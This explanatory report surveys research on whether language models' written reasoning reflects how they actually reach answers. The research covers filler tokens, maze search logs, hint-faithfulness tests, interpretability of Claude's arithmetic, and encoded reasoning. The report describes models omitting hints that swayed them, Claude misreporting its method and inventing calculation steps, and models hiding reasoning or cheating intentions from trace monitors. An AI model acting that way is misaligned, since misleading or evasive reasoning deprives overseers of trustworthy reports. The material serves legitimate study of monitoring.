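Twelve strings form 66 pairs. At each dot, the model can add one pair and look for a third string that cancels the sum. At the answer's position, it then only has to check whether any dot produced a match. To test whether the dots held useful results, the researchers froze all of a trained model except its last attention layer, then retrained that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots available.

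The models learned to use dots only under special conditions. Half of their training examples had written steps instead of dots, and none of those steps depended on an earlier one. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models that answered immediately, and training on steps that built on one another generally failed too. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, gained nothing from dots on ordinary tests.

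Some larger models now benefit without any such training. In *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), DeepSeek V3 solved 31 per cent of small systems of equations when it answered immediately and up to 61 per cent with dots. Kimi K2's accuracy rose from 18 to 36 per cent. Counting "1 2 3 4 5" helped about as much as dots. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its accuracy rose only from 21 to 24 per cent.

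The researchers also applied the model's output layer to its intermediate states during the dots, to find the token each state was closest to. In the problems with two facts, the first number tended to appear early in the row of dots, the second number later, and the sum just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

They then replaced the internal states at the dots with states from a different question. For questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", this moved the other question's answer from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers. The model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases.

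The model was reasoning by this report's definition, because its answer depended on intermediate results, even though none of them appeared in the text. The fact that writing helps a model therefore does not show that the readable content matters. Someone with the weights could still access the hidden results. An automated method that used only the internal states recovered 82 to 94 per cent of the intermediate values, though the tasks divided neatly into steps.

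### Search logs for the wrong maze

A trace can also contain irrelevant content instead of meaningless dots. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, gave models such traces. The models had to find a route through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. A standard search program called A* can solve these mazes and log each square it considers, along with the estimated distance to the goal.

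The researchers trained models with about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model learned from the routes alone. Another learned to write the program's log before the route. A third learned from shuffled logs, so each maze came with the log of a search through a different maze. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 new mazes.

| Training examples | Correct routes | Valid logs among correct routes |
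|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 10.0% | No logs |
| Routes with their own logs | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Routes with logs from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

On a different type of maze, one with loops, the model trained on shuffled logs scored 89.1 per cent, compared with 56.2 per cent for the model trained on correct logs. Shuffling only some of the logs could lower accuracy, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency in the training data matters more than whether the logs are correct. A position paper from the same group, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), draws the same conclusion. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati compares traces to the mumbling people do to jog their memory.

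The experiment shows that a model can benefit greatly from writing a trace that does not record how it solved the problem. It provides much less evidence about the model trained on correct logs, because that model had logs worth using, while the one trained on shuffled logs learned that the log was unrelated to the maze. The logs and routes of the model trained on correct logs usually agreed, which is only weak evidence that it used the logs. The mazes in the table have no loops, so each has only one direct route, and a valid log will agree with a correct route however the model found either. A better test would be to alter the log halfway through and see whether the route changes.

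Researchers have run similar tests on ordinary language models. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning traces of Claude models or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answers varied substantially by task. Quanta Magazine reports a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30 to 60 per cent of the steps had little effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Some of those steps may still have mattered as a group. If a model works out a result twice, deleting either version alone changes nothing, but deleting both might change the answer.

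The maze models were small, and the researchers trained them for this experiment. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion weights. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed all accepted that such findings may not always carry over to the newest systems.

### Hints that go unmentioned

To test whether a trace is faithful, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer, which they can arrange by adding a hint to the question. Chen and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

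Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without hints, then answered them again with hints that pointed to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believed the answer was B. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as an influence. This happened 10,276 times. He then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning trace in each of these cases acknowledged the hint.

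On average, the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases. The rate was 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's number of weights did not predict its rate well. Models acknowledged 79.4 per cent of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5 per cent of those presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

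The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier result. Young thinks this is probably because his hints were more explicit, his judge had a broader standard, and the model may have changed. When he used a different procedure to classify the same traces, Qwen3.5-27B's rate rose from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. Some of the switches may also have happened by chance, since Young ran each version of a question only once. In those cases, a trace that leaves out the hint may be faithful.

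Even so, these rates help us judge how strongly an omission suggests that a model ignored a hint. Suppose that models leave 95 per cent of the hints they ignore out of their traces. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale leaves out about 10 per cent of the hints it uses, so it would be about 9 times as likely to omit a hint it ignored as one it used. For Seed-1.6-Flash, which leaves out about 60 per cent of the hints it uses, the ratio is only about 1.6.

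People who see only the final answer learn even less. Words referring to the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93 per cent of the traces and none of the final answers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine.

Models that write long traces seem to mention hints more often than models that don't. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), R1 mentioned one type of cue in 59.4 per cent of the answers it had switched, compared with 6.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For another type, the figure was zero for both models. The use of helpful hints may be particularly hard to detect from a trace. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 mentioned 94.6 per cent of harmful hints to logic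 puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A trace for the puzzle about Oliver and Jacob could therefore present the answer as the model's own work even if the model took it from a hint.

There is also evidence that a hint's influence can begin before the model writes anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a result by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained probes on models' internal states from before the trace began. The probes predicted whether the model would use the hint as accurately as another language model that read the whole trace.

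### How Claude adds 36 and 59

When researchers add a hint, they already know one cause of the model's answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead tried to trace how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its answers. One example was the sum 36 + 59.

Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other gets the last digit from the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give the correct answer, 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

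When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, Claude said it had used the method taught at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1. The model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found that it made a rough estimate of the total instead of carrying the 1.

The internal account came from several steps of work:

1. The researchers trained a *replacement model*, which imitates Claude's feed-forward layers with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active on any one text, and many of them correspond to a recognisable idea. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, presents this method.
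2. For the sum in question, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer, and dropped the weak connections.
3. To find out what the features stood for, they plotted the activity of each one on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" shows up in such a plot as a regular grid of points, and a feature for "total near 92" as a diagonal band.
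4. They changed features inside the original model to see whether its output changed as predicted.

In one of these interventions, Claude had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a list of references. The year is 1959 + 36, or 1995, and the same feature for 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, Claude's answer changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

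This is strong evidence for what that feature does, but the test did not cover the path that estimates the total. The replacement model is only an approximation, and it keeps Claude's attention patterns fixed without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other explanations might pass the same tests, as Méloux and colleagues found in much smaller networks.

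Claude wrote its explanation after it had answered, so the explanation could not have caused the answer. The case is therefore evidence against trusting how a model describes its method after answering, and weaker evidence about reasoning written before the answer. Lindsey and colleagues think Claude's explanation didn't match its method because it learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but learned to do sums through a separate process.

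*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of this research, includes examples of steps that Claude wrote before its answer. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the square root of 64, so the written step matched an internal one. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign that it had. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

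### When a result has to pass through the text

For some tasks, there is a mathematical reason to expect the content of a trace to matter. A model with 60 layers performs 60 steps in a row for each token, however hard the question is. Attention lets it use results from earlier positions, but layer 10 can use only what layer 9 computed there, not what layer 50 computed. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as a token the model writes.

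A trace of 1,000 tokens allows up to 60,000 sequential steps, while 1,000 dots allow only 60. The dots let the model do more work in parallel, which is enough for 3SUM because the model can check the pairs independently. But if a task needs more than 60 sequential steps, the model has to write some intermediate result into the text.

Complexity theory gives a more general version of this argument. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length, provided the number of components doesn't grow too fast. Pfau and colleagues explain that a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in this class, even with many dots. With a long enough trace, it can solve problems outside it.

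One problem that probably lies outside the class is to follow five cups through a list of shuffles and give their final order. The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The number of layers stays the same as the list gets longer, and the model stores its numbers with limited precision.
- Following the cups really is outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.
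- The model can't feed its internal states back into itself without writing anything.

The last assumption does not hold for every design. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) analyses models that loop through the same layers, as Lam-Muir's did, and proves that they can solve some problems using far fewer loops than the number of steps another model would have to write out. These models could carry out a long calculation without writing down any of the steps.

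The theory also doesn't establish how long a list has to be before an actual model needs to write. A model could combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which would reduce 1,024 shuffles to one in ten rounds. Sixty layers might be plenty for that. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for other problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. The puzzle about Oliver and Jacob is so short that a model could probably solve it without writing anything, so the argument gives little reason to trust a trace for it.

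If this is right, traces should be more informative on tasks a model can solve only by writing. Brauer and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues, who argue that on such tasks models struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor that reads the trace, unless they have significant help. Brauer and colleagues' own experiments offer some indirect support, since the steps DeepSeek V3 wrote for a system of equations evidently kept pace with its computation. Each intermediate value appeared in the model's internal states just before the place where the model wrote it down. When the model wrote dots instead of steps, the values appeared in the same order as in an ordinary single pass.

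However, difficulty alone does not make a model's written steps reliable. The cosine was too hard for Claude, and it invented the steps it wrote. In the maze experiments, the share of correct routes with valid logs fell from 87.9 per cent on mazes of familiar difficulty to 51.8 per cent on the hardest. Rewarding a model for correct routes did not reliably increase the share of valid logs either. In one case, it raised accuracy from 56 to 89 per cent, but the share of valid logs fell from 81 to 43 per cent.

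### Results that readers can misread

Even when a model has to pass a result through its text, the result need not be in a form that people understand. Each token can carry several bits of information, and the model could use some of them to encode results. For example, it might write "thus" when a running total is odd and "so" when it is even, then use that choice later. A reader would see an ordinary argument and not notice the encoding. The logs for the wrong mazes might conceivably work like this, though they might equally have served as filler, like the dots.

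Young cites experiments by Roger and Greenblatt in which language models encoded reasoning in the wording of their traces. Brauer and colleagues report that Baker and colleagues also found that strongly rewarding a model for traces that satisfied a monitor could teach it to keep cheating while hiding its intentions from that monitor. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the traces of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

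Rewording a trace tests whether the model has hidden a result in its choice of words. If it has, a paraphrase with the same meaning should destroy the result, and the model should get more answers wrong. If accuracy doesn't fall, the answer probably doesn't depend on such a code. This is only a partial check, because it would not reveal a hint that the trace had left out. The argument that the model wrote to justify the hinted answer would still lead to that answer after rewording.
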